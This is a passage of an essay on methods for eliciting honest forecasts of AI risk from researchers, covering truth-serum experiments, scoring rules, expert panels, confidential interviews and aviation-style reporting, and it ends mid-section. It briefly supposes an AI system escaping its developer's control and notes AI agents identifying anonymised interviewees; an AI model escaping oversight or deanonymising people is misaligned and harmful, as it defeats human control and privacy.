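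This criticism weakens the claim that bad practice is the norm more than it weakens the comparison between the two groups, which answered the same questions. But the wording of the answers may matter more than the incentive. In a follow-up with 133 people at a conference, John and her colleagues offered some respondents only "yes" and "no", and others a scale from "never" to "frequently". Respondents given "yes" and "no" admitted to an average of 3.8 practices out of 25, while those given the scale admitted to 6.0, a 60% increase. The truth serum in the main survey produced an 11% increase. Someone surveying AI researchers might likewise learn more by letting them say that they are "occasionally" worried than by paying them.

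### Invented names, coins and dice

Nobody knows how many psychologists have falsified data, so a higher admission rate does not prove that people were more honest. Weaver and Prelec avoided this problem by asking people which items they recognised on a list of names and terms, a third of which were invented. Their first experiment tested 133 people in university laboratories. Some could win $25 if their truth-serum scores were in the top third, while the rest had a random one in three chance of winning the same amount. Both groups also predicted how many others would recognise each item.

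People in the control group claimed to recognise 20% of the invented items, compared with 14% under the truth serum. When Weaver and Prelec also paid people 10 cents for every item they said they recognised, the rate rose to 42% without the truth serum but stayed at 14% with it. People under the truth serum still recognised about as many real items as the control group did, so they were not just denying everything. In a second experiment, with 117 people and a payment of 25 cents instead of 10, the rates were 55% without the truth serum and 16% with it.

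The truth serum also did better than asking people to swear to tell the truth. Weaver and Prelec had one group sign an oath and paid another by truth-serum scores. Both groups were also offered 15 cents for each item they said they recognised. The oath group claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, and the truth-serum group claimed to recognise 21%.

In another experiment, people voted on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to a public arts agency. In a real vote, 44% were in favour, compared with 76% in a hypothetical one, presumably because a hypothetical donation cost them nothing. With the truth serum, 47% favoured the hypothetical donation, close to the real result. An earlier study by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee was less encouraging. Lehmann reports that 40% of their participants voted to donate when the donation was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when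 it was hypothetical with a truth serum. Warning people about the bias worked equally well.

In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) asked 3,854 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk to toss a coin five times and report the results. They paid participants a cent for each head they reported. The control group reported 43% tails. The other group read that an algorithm would score their honesty and that the top third would receive an extra 50 cents. They reported 47% tails, which removed more than half of the shortfall from 50%.

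Another 3,007 people rolled dice and earned more for higher numbers. Those who read about the algorithm again gave more believable results, though still not fully honest ones. Frank and colleagues showed some of these people the current truth-serum score next to each possible answer. This did not make them significantly more honest than the announcement alone did.

The coin experiment is a poor test of the truth serum formula. Everyone already knows how honest reports of coin tosses would split between heads and tails, and the formula gives people no reason to be honest when they know this. People probably lied less because they had read that an algorithm would assess their honesty.

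### Two registered reports

*Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (Schoenegger and Verheyen, 2022) repeated an earlier study by Schoenegger, in which the truth serum had changed people's answers to four of seven questions on philosophical subjects such as whether torture is ever permissible. The repeat was a *registered report*, meaning reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data, so the researchers couldn't choose a convenient analysis after seeing the results.

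Researchers randomly divided 706 people in Britain into four groups. The first group received only a basic fee. In the second group, the top-scoring third of respondents received an extra £1, but the instructions mentioned only the quality of the answers. The third group predicted others' answers as well as giving their own, but could not earn a bonus. The fourth group received the full truth serum, which combined the predictions, the £1 bonus and a statement that the bonus rewarded truthful answers.

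The truth-serum group's answers did not differ significantly from the basic-fee group's on any of the seven questions. The difference on one question narrowly missed significance, with a *p*-value of 0.007006 against a threshold of 0.007. Schoenegger and Verheyen counted the overall result as a failed replication, but they did not rule out effects too small for a study of this size to detect. The questions may also have been a weak test. Online respondents have little reason to lie about the nature of truth, so there may have been little dishonesty to reduce.

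Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, chose more sensitive statements, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." They asked 877 people from six English-speaking countries to rate their agreement with ten of these from one to five. Some received a fixed fee, and others could also earn bonuses under the truth serum. Neville and Williams suspected that earlier truth serums had failed because people doubted that the bonus was real, so they paid some of the second group halfway through.

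People agreed less with the unpleasant statements under the truth serum, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Average total agreement was 25.0 out of 50 with a fixed fee, 23.1 with the truth serum, and 22.9 with the truth serum and an early payment. The early payment evidently made no difference.

The truth serum may have made people less honest. Neville and Williams suggest that people who knew researchers would scrutinise their answers may have tried harder to look respectable. But the lower scores may also have been the more honest ones. Random answers average 30 out of 50, so if the truth serum made people more careful, their scores could have fallen towards their real opinions. Neville and Williams also concede that they may have misjudged which answers people find embarrassing. Many people might not be ashamed to say that younger workers are usually more productive.

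A survey about AI risk would have the same difficulty. If a payment raised the average estimate of extinction risk, researchers might have stopped hiding their fears, or those who would otherwise have given a quick, low answer might have thought for longer. The surveyor couldn't tell which from the average alone.

### The payment, the promise and the predictions

A truth serum combines money, a promise that honesty pays and the task of predicting other people's answers. The predictions are probably the least important part. In John's survey, Weaver and Prelec's first two experiments and the coin-toss experiment, the control groups made predictions too, so the extra thought that predicting requires can't explain why the truth-serum groups answered differently. Schoenegger and Verheyen found that, compared with the basic fee alone, making predictions changed the answers significantly on only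 one of the seven questions. That difference disappeared in a stricter test that allowed for chance variation in both groups.

More money alone does not seem to help either. In the same experiment, people offered the chance to earn the £1 bonus, with no mention of honesty, gave much the same answers as people offered only the basic fee.

Lehmann uses the term *intimidation method* for promising people that honesty will maximise their reward without telling them how. He argues that nearly all tests of the truth serum are tests of this promise, because people who don't know the formula can't respond to it. He concludes that intimidation reliably improves accuracy, but that the evidence for the mechanisms themselves is limited and generally weak. Neville and Williams' results, which came out shortly after his review, make his conclusion about intimidation less secure. Lehmann himself cites another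 exception, a study in which the promise made no difference to what people said about their health, well-being and knowledge of languages.

One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments suggests that the scores can influence people who have been told nothing about honesty. They asked 27 people which items they recognised and showed them after each answer how much they had earned. At first, these participants claimed to recognise invented items about as often as anyone else. By the last quarter of the 60 items, they did so less often than an earlier control group, apparently because they had learned that it lost them money. But the sample was tiny, and a survey that asks one question about extinction gives respondents no chance to learn. Showing them how much each answer earns would also reveal what their colleagues were saying.

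### When people can see the payments

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues showed people exactly how peer prediction would pay them. They recruited more than 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk to play 20 or 30 rounds of a Halloween game in groups of three or four. Each player secretly received one of two kinds of sweet from the same house, and the mix of sweets depended on the type of house. Players told a clown which sweet they had, and the clown paid each of them according to what the others said. They could not talk to each other but could see what the others had claimed in earlier rounds.

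Gao and colleagues tested a payment rule under which honest players would earn an average of 91 cents a round, while a group that always claimed the same sweet would earn $1.20 or $1.50. Most players learned to give the same answer every time, so their claims gave no information about the sweets. The researchers then tried a rule that paid only 15 cents when everyone gave the same answer, compared with an average of 50 cents for honesty. Players stopped all making the same claim, but they still weren't honest. In a control version that paid a fixed amount regardless of the answers, most players consistently told the truth, so people were less honest when they were paid for honesty.

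Lehmann points out that the game made collusion unusually easy, because people played it many times and telling the truth took no effort. Gao and colleagues had also told them that false claims were acceptable. Another experiment that year found that simple payments of this kind encouraged effort, and that workers did not seem to settle on meaningless answers. People answering a one-off survey have no earlier rounds to learn from, but AI researchers who know each other might not need them to collude.

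In the most encouraging test with visible payments, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) studied *peer betting*, an extension of the Bayesian market. According to Lehmann, they explained the rewards completely and did not hint that honesty was the best strategy. In one study, people guessed which of two boxes was the right one, and could do an unpaid task to draw a marble from the right box as a clue. The peer-betting group did more of these tasks than people on a fixed fee, but fewer than people betting on the real outcome. In another study, peer betting increased by 10% the number of people who admitted breaking safety guidance on infectious disease.

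But people in that second study also said they understood the survey less well. In a separate experiment, a very similar method, a Bayesian market, had no effect on honesty.

### What AI researchers would make of the promise

Surveyors usually don't tell respondents the truth serum's formula. Weaver and Prelec think that explaining it could confuse people or encourage them to game it. Such secrecy would hardly work on AI researchers. Prelec's original paper is five pages long, and the score for predictions uses the same kind of logarithmic penalty used to train language models, so a curious respondent could simulate the whole survey in an afternoon.

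Respondents would soon find that surveyors promise too much. Neville and Williams told people about "an algorithm for detecting truth-telling", wording close to that used by Frank and colleagues. But the Bayesian truth serum can't detect whether a single answer is true, and it rewards honesty only if its assumptions hold. Lehmann therefore considers the usual promise potentially deceptive, and cites a study in which honest people did not earn the most.

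A researcher who catches the surveyor exaggerating about the payments may also stop believing the promise of anonymity, which probably does more than the payments to protect candour. The surveyor could publish the formula and say that honesty pays best on average if most other people are honest and start from similar beliefs. This would be accurate, but none of these experiments tested whether such a cautious promise has any effect. Peer betting may suit AI researchers better, because it doesn't depend on withholding information from them.

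### Payments compared with career stakes

In the experiments, people could earn very little by lying. They could gain at most 5 cents by reporting false coin tosses, while the honesty bonus was 50 cents. Weaver and Prelec deliberately made honesty more profitable in their first experiment. People could have made an average of $4.17 more by claiming to recognise everything, but the chance of the $25 prize was worth $8.33.

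An AI company employee may have far more to lose. In the earlier truth serum example, which paid $100 a point, a worried researcher gained about $30 by answering honestly. Suppose exposure would cost this researcher $300,000 in pay or equity. A 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure is then an expected loss of $30, which cancels the gain from honesty.

A surveyor could raise the payments, but this soon becomes expensive. Because the scores add up to zero at a weight of 1, the whole cost of the survey is the fixed fee paid to each respondent so that no one loses money. In the example, an honest respondent can lose up to about 0.99 points, so at $100 a point each respondent needs a fee of about $99.

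| Chance of exposure | Expected loss for a worried researcher | Payment per point needed to offset it | Cost of surveying 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $30 | $100 | About $20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $300 | $1,000 | About $200,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $3,000 | $10,000 | About $2 million |

Even the higher payments would only make a worried researcher indifferent between honesty and lying. Reducing the chance of exposure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, for example by not collecting names, would cut the researcher's expected loss by $2,970 without raising payments.

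The payments can also reveal respondents' answers. If 40% of the 200 are worried and everyone answers honestly, each worried respondent receives about $141 and each unworried one about $71. Anyone who sees the bank transfer can work out the answer. Donating the money to charity, as John and her colleagues did, avoids this problem, but a donation may mean little to someone who fears losing their job. Weaver and Prelec themselves suggest that anonymity may work better than payment for questions about stigmatised behaviour.

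Payment can therefore supplement anonymity but not replace it. It may be most useful against the carelessness that anonymity can encourage. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, people under the truth serum spent almost a minute (about 14%) longer on the questionnaire than the control group. A modest payment might at least lead AI researchers to think longer about their estimates.

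## Can forecasts be scored when the answer may never be known?

Forecasting tournaments pay people according to what later happens, but nobody could collect a prize after human extinction. Even a disaster with survivors may be too far off for a prize to matter. Under the Brier scoring rule, a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% but reports 2% loses an average of 64 cents on a $100 prize. If the prize is due in 2100 and savings earn 3% a year above inflation, that loss is worth about 7 cents today.

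### Bets on catastrophe

Prediction markets have the same flaw. A contract that pays $1 if AI wipes out humanity is worthless to buyers, however likely they think that is, because they would not be alive to collect. A price near zero therefore would not show that traders think the risk is low.

Bettors can avoid this by paying the pessimist in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Suppose both sides would accept 3% interest a year if the world were sure to survive, so that $100 in 2017 is worth about $147 in 2030. Since $147 is about 73% of $200, the terms suit a borrower who puts the chance of the world ending above about 27% and a lender who puts it below that.

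Such bets are a poor measure of moderate fears because they are loans, and people borrow for many reasons. Suppose a researcher would pay at most 3% a year on a ten-year loan that was certain to fall due. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody will be around to repay it, she should accept a rate of up to about 4.1%. If she thinks the chance is 2%, she should accept up to about 3.2%. The rates people will pay vary by more than this difference for ordinary reasons, so the lender couldn't tell whether a researcher was frightened or short of cash. The lender also has to know whom to collect from, which makes it hard to bet anonymously.

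### Questions that resolve soon

Forecasters can instead answer questions about the next year or two. AI Digest, a website about AI trends, surveyed 421 people at the start of 2025 on where AI would stand at the end of that year. The research group Epoch AI helped compare their forecasts with what happened.

| Subject | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
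| Score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |
| OpenAI raising its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high" | 30% chance | It did |

Three-quarters of the forecasters saw a more than 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome. If they had been exaggerating AI's power for effect, they would probably have overestimated its hacking skills and revenue, but they underestimated both. They also thought OpenAI would more likely than not leave its rating of biological and similar risks unchanged. Some expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on hacking tests, so part of the error on Cybench, one such test, came from doubts about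 the companies' candour rather than the technology.

The results are weaker evidence of who is right in the long run. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. Two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree by decades about when machines will outperform humans, because one of them thinks the tests are a poor measure of useful work. And a researcher who answers every checkable question honestly can still give an insincere answer about extinction, since nobody will score it.

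Surveyors can partly close this gap by linking the two kinds of question. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 5%, and says it would be 15% if an AI system escaped its developer's control before 2029 and 3% if none did. These answers are consistent only if the researcher puts the chance of an escape at about 17%, because 0.17 × 15% + 0.83 × 3% is about 5%. If the same researcher says 50% on a scored question about escapes, their answers imply a 9% chance of extinction. Comparing the answers would flag someone who understated only the headline number, but not someone who also understated the conditional answers. It would also flag honest people who get the arithmetic wrong.

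### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal scoring* rewards forecasters for predicting what another capable group will forecast, so forecasts can be scored without waiting for the event. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) suggest recruiting people with strong records, dividing them into two teams that can't communicate, and asking each person to predict the other team's median. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. They recommend *superforecasters*, people selected for unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments.

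If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, each person does best by looking for it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a *Schelling point*, an answer people can settle on without talking to each other.

But forecasters could also all settle on an answer that takes less effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win only if all three give the same number. They could do serious modelling and all say 500 million, but they would also win if they all typed zero. Typing zero no longer wins if everyone knows that at least one of the three always gives an answer based on serious modelling.

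Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve by the end of the month, such as the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. The accuracy and matching groups did about equally well on the main measure, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which also counted how well people judged their own uncertainty, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

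This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring encourages effort, but it is a weak test for AI risk because forecasting the weather in Sydney honestly doesn't endanger anyone's career or reputation. The 17 superforecasters on the panel could also win prizes for accuracy, so people who tried to match them were aiming at forecasters with a direct reason to be right. Neither group has that reason when the question is about extinction.

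The main objection is that reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting the respectable answer. Karger and colleagues' own model shows how this could happen. In it, a forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and about being close to the others' average, with weight π, which grows with the prize. The best report is then

(α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

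In the model, people have no reason to expect others' estimates to be higher or lower than their own, so their own estimate is also their best guess of the average, and they report it. But suppose a researcher believes the risk is 10% and expects everyone else to say 2%. The researcher's best report is 6% if the prize and the truth matter equally, and 2.8% if the prize matters nine times as much. Pluralistic ignorance would therefore distort the results even if every forecaster were privately worried, because each would shift their report towards a consensus that does not exist.

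Karger and colleagues reply that superforecasters have proved accurate on many subjects, so a forecaster who assumes they are biased will usually lose money. That argument is convincing for elections and epidemics but less so for AI catastrophe, where nobody has a track record and a forecaster may reasonably suspect that people known for sober judgment will avoid alarming numbers.

Agreement between teams doesn't prove that their forecasts are accurate either. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predict how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. But the forecasters' median prediction for deaths in 2021 under existing policies was about 110,000, and the country had recorded almost 317,000 by 29 September of that year.

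In an anonymous questionnaire afterwards, 12 of the 19 of these forecasters who completed it said they had always reported what they believed, and seven said they had sometimes reported something else. Those seven put the average difference at 15%. That is modest, but forecasters had little reason to be embarrassed about their views on school closures.

Reciprocal scoring is therefore better suited to getting careful forecasts than to finding out what a particular person thinks. A surveyor who wants both can ask people for their own view and for a prediction about others, and pay only for the prediction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends using reciprocal scores alongside ordinary accuracy scores. It also proposes scoring people on how well they predict others' judgments of an explanation's quality, or of how much a policy would reduce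 a risk.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method relies on anonymity and repetition instead of payment. Experts revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's answers. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s, partly to stop senior or talkative people from dominating expert panels.

For the 2026 study by MIT and the University of Queensland, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, in three rounds held in late 2025. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for 18 of the 24 if current trends continued, and for only five if governments and companies took reasonable, cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm, so an expensive cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The categories overlap, so their probabilities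 shouldn't be added up.

According to MIT Sloan, the researchers limited the influence of individual interests by collecting contributions anonymously, removing identifying details and reporting only group results. If there were details to remove, at least some answers were probably confidential rather than anonymous. Hiding names from the other experts lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous one, and lets either change their mind, without losing face. But an expert who wants stricter regulation can still exaggerate the risks, and a Delphi study normally offers no reward for accuracy.

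Repeated rounds also make it harder to tell what people sincerely think. Suppose an expert says 30%, sees that the median is 10%, and then says 15%. The expert may have learned something from the others' arguments or may just not want to be an outlier. First-round answers are probably a better guide to what people believed beforehand, though last-round answers draw on more information. Researchers could separate learning from conformity by showing the arguments to all the experts and the median to only a random half of them.

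### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament combined several of these methods. Karger, Tetlock and their colleagues ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others in their own group, and finally joined teams that mixed experts with superforecasters.

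The organisers scored forecasts on short-term questions against actual outcomes and used reciprocal scoring for long-term ones. They also offered rewards for good arguments. Participants debated online under usernames, but their forecasts were confidential rather than anonymous, because the organisers had chosen them for their expertise or past accuracy and had to pay them.

Four months of argument barely changed the forecasts of the AI experts or the superforecasters. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

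The organisers later reported that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These forecasters also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. The organisers suggested that people look harder for evidence that suits them when there is little risk of events proving them wrong. However, someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable would also give unremarkable short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones, so this pattern doesn't by itself show exaggeration.

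Each side also had a reputation to protect. Superforecasters are known for caution, and a high estimate of extinction risk could look like a lapse. Some of the experts worked on existential risk for a living, so a very low estimate would have cast doubt on the need for their jobs. The tournament couldn't show whether either pressure affected the estimates, because everyone answered under the same conditions.

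In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, the nonprofit behind the tournament, published an assessment of the short-term forecasts. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress on three well-known tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction risk, but it doesn't prove that the experts' 3% is closer to the truth, because AI could improve faster than expected without killing everyone.

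### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a roughly monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 are policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

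The organisers invited highly cited authors, staff at AI companies and people on *TIME* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI. They also asked panellists to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which should help keep the panel from being a group of friends. Even so, 28% of the experts who answered the first survey had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those originally invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, against 18% of those invited. The organisers give more weight to underrepresented groups and report that this barely changes the results. But weighting can't correct the results if frightened employees stay away and calmer colleagues answer in their place.

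Experts receive about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83. The organisers also offer prizes for accurate forecasts and well-written explanations. They score accuracy with proper scoring rules, but Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the best performers can encourage extreme forecasts. If only the top few people win, a forecaster may have a better chance with a bold guess than with an honest forecast that resembles everyone else's.

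The panel's forecasts are confidential rather than anonymous because the organisers need to pay individuals and follow their answers over time. The organisers publish group results and quote explanations without names. The explanations average 92 words, and an expert who writes one for every question could soon produce enough text for an AI system to try to identify them, if anyone released it in full.

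Most of the early questions were about measurable things, such as electricity use and private investment in AI. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on these questions. If industry staff had been adjusting their forecasts to suit their companies, we might expect them to differ from the economists. But these subjects are much less sensitive than extinction.

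### Results from spring 2026

The panel can show whether individuals change their minds, which one-off surveys can't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters repeated a forecast in April and May that they had made the previous summer. They rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

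The next survey, in May and June, covered harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert saw a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both put the chance that it will come by 2035 at 50%. Multiplying each group's two figures gives a rough chance of 31% to 35% by 2035, so the organisers may be able to score many of these forecasts within the panellists' careers.

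The 62% is not an estimate of existential risk, since most panellists had in mind errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. The financial threshold is $100 billion, the same figure the MIT study used for a catastrophe, which shows how much the label can affect a headline.

For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median expert's estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

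| AI progress up to 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, with AI still an assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the 10% is slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave for the same kind of catastrophe in the 2022 tournament, which didn't ask them to assume rapid progress. More of the tournament's experts studied existential risk, which probably explains much of the difference.

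Speed may not explain the whole gap between the two rows. Karger and colleagues warn of a similar problem with forecasts about mask mandates. A forecaster who believes masks save lives may still predict more deaths if there is a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one in a bad epidemic. Panellists may likewise associate rapid progress with fierce competition and weak regulation, so their forecasts may partly reflect the effects of both.

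The superforecasters' 70% is weak evidence that AI experts tone down their estimates. Superforecasters' reputations come mostly from forecasting world events, so they should have less reason than AI experts to protect the industry, and their figure is higher. But the gap is only eight points, the two groups know different things, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were much less worried than the experts about extinction. If career pressure affects the experts' confidential answers, it doesn't consistently push them in one direction.

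The panel has also been asked about the possible benefits of AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the following survey, describes forecasts that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy. Panellists who wanted only to alarm the public would be very unlikely to make such forecasts.

### The wording dispute

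LEAP's first report, published in November 2025, misdescribed one of its results. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of rapid AI progress. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. Readers pointed out online that the 23% was therefore a predicted share of votes, not a probability.

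Experts with very different beliefs can give the same 23% forecast. One might think there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that all the panellists will choose "rapid" if it happens and none will if it doesn't. Another might think rapid progress is impossible but expect 23% of panellists to choose "rapid" anyway because they are too easily impressed. Both should answer 23%, because each expects, on average, that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid".

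The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The organisers used squared error for such questions, which rewards people for giving the average they expect. If they had used the plain distance between forecast and result, the first expert would have done best by answering zero, since that is the more likely outcome. Few people would work this out halfway through a survey, especially after reading several pages describing the scenarios. At least one participant later said he had misread the question as asking for his own probability, and others probably did the same.

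By early December 2025, the organisers had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. They defended asking about the vote, because experts in 2030 may disagree about whether progress has been rapid, while anyone can count votes. They also trust the panel's collective judgment more than any one person's. Those are good reasons to ask about the vote, but they don't justify leaving out the simpler question. If the survey had asked both, the organisers could have scored the forecast of the vote and still learned what each expert believed.

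A milder version of the problem returned in the spring 2026 results. The survey asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median answers were 80% and 2050. The Institute's text described this accurately, but its heading presented AGI itself as something most experts expect this century, with 2050 as the median date. This again treated the panel's agreement as the arrival of AGI, and it left out that the 2050 date assumes the panel does agree. Together, the two medians imply only about a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050.

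### Forecasts from inside the laboratories

There is little public evidence of what AI laboratory employees forecast when their names are hidden. Twenty of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. That is enough to publish a median for the group, but too few to break the forecasts down by company and seniority without making individuals identifiable.

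Inside information is another difficulty. Murphy and colleagues mention that several panellists skip questions because they have it. An employee who has seen an unreleased model's test results could reveal a company secret by forecasting them, or win a prize unfairly. Skipping the question is honourable, but it removes the best-informed answers. In late 2025, LEAP's experts expected the best score on a difficult programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and some OpenAI employees presumably could have made a better forecast.

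Reciprocal scoring would discourage insiders from using what they know, even if their employers allowed it, because a forecaster gains nothing from a fact that the other team can't discover. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will usually find it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure foreign-language article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument doesn't hold for a company's confidential test result, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding.

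Employees could also forecast under a pseudonym on a public website and build a track record without naming their employer. But a run of unusually accurate predictions about one company's products would suggest where the forecaster works, and the timing of each forecast might narrow down the team. The employees with the most informative forecasts would therefore get the least protection from a pseudonym. If the site pays real money, they may also be breaking a contract or the law.

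An insider can estimate the chance of extinction by 2100 without revealing any secrets. Employers have less reason to forbid that forecast than one about next month's model, but nobody can score the extinction forecast.

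## What comes out through confidential interviews, reporting channels and joint statements?

Outside surveys and forecasting panels, AI company employees also reveal what they think by talking to academics or journalists who promise not to name them, reporting dangers to a regulator, or signing open letters. They can use these channels to explain themselves at length or disclose facts that no questionnaire asks for, but it is usually harder to tell how many of their colleagues would say the same.

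### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and covered AI systems that could take over AI research. Seven of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and four had left one of those companies. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

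The interviews were confidential, and the team promised to replace names with pseudonyms and delete the recordings. Participants could skip questions and review their quotes before publication. The paper still includes details that could help identify them. Its list of participants gives only a type of employer and a job, but an appendix adds one doctoral student's university and the country where one professor works. Most quotes carry a participant number, so a reader can collect much of what each person said. The paper also names conference workshops where the team found participants. An AI agent like the ones that identified scientists from Anthropic's published transcripts could start from the workshops' lists of speakers and authors.

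Of the 25 researchers, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, researchers said this automation would amplify other dangers, and in 17 they feared AI would advance faster than anyone could understand or control it.

The 20 out of 25 is not an estimate for AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues looked for people who had worked on related subjects, and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Of the 182 people they invited, 25 took part. They also used Anthropic's model Claude to sort people's positions for the paper's charts, and did not measure how often two human readers would agree on the sorting.

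Interviews let people express views that a questionnaire would oversimplify. Of the 25 people interviewed, 20 ranked automated AI research among the gravest risks and 16 doubted on technical grounds that AI progress would become explosive, so at least 11 held both views. A surveyor who asked about only one of these views could have counted the same person as alarmed or as sceptical, depending on the question.

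Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, and their comments suggest that the subject is harder to raise in a university than in an AI company. Everyone interviewed at the leading companies said that AI that improves itself was regularly discussed internally and that these discussions were welcome. A doctoral student said academics who bring it up risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding, though this is a second-hand account.

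This seems to conflict with Movchan's poll, in which most AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting. Both could be right, since people at a company may enjoy discussing superintelligence in general but not welcome an engineer's objection to next week's launch. People who agree to an hour-long interview are also probably more comfortable talking than their colleagues.

The academics' scepticism may be sincere. Several participants pointed to the field's history of broken promises, and others said that believers tend to leave universities for AI companies. Company staff have also watched the technology improve firsthand, though some sceptics thought the companies exaggerate to please investors. Field and colleagues did not compare what people said in confidence with what they say under their own names, so the interviews cannot show how much of the scepticism comes from fear rather than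 from these other causes.

Half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep AI internal once it can do AI research. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, so the count depends on how the team classified the more hedged answers. If the researchers who expected this are right, the public will increasingly depend on company employees to learn what the most capable systems can do.

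### How aviation collects reports

American pilots have been able to report dangers in confidence to a national system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, since 1976. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew reported this through United's new internal programme, and United warned its other pilots but had no way to warn anyone else. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* traces the national system to this accident.

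The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted the reports but realised that pilots would not confide in the agency that can suspend their licences. It therefore turned to NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, which has no power to punish pilots. According to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, the FAA still funds the system and provides the legal protection, while NASA handles the reports.

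NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

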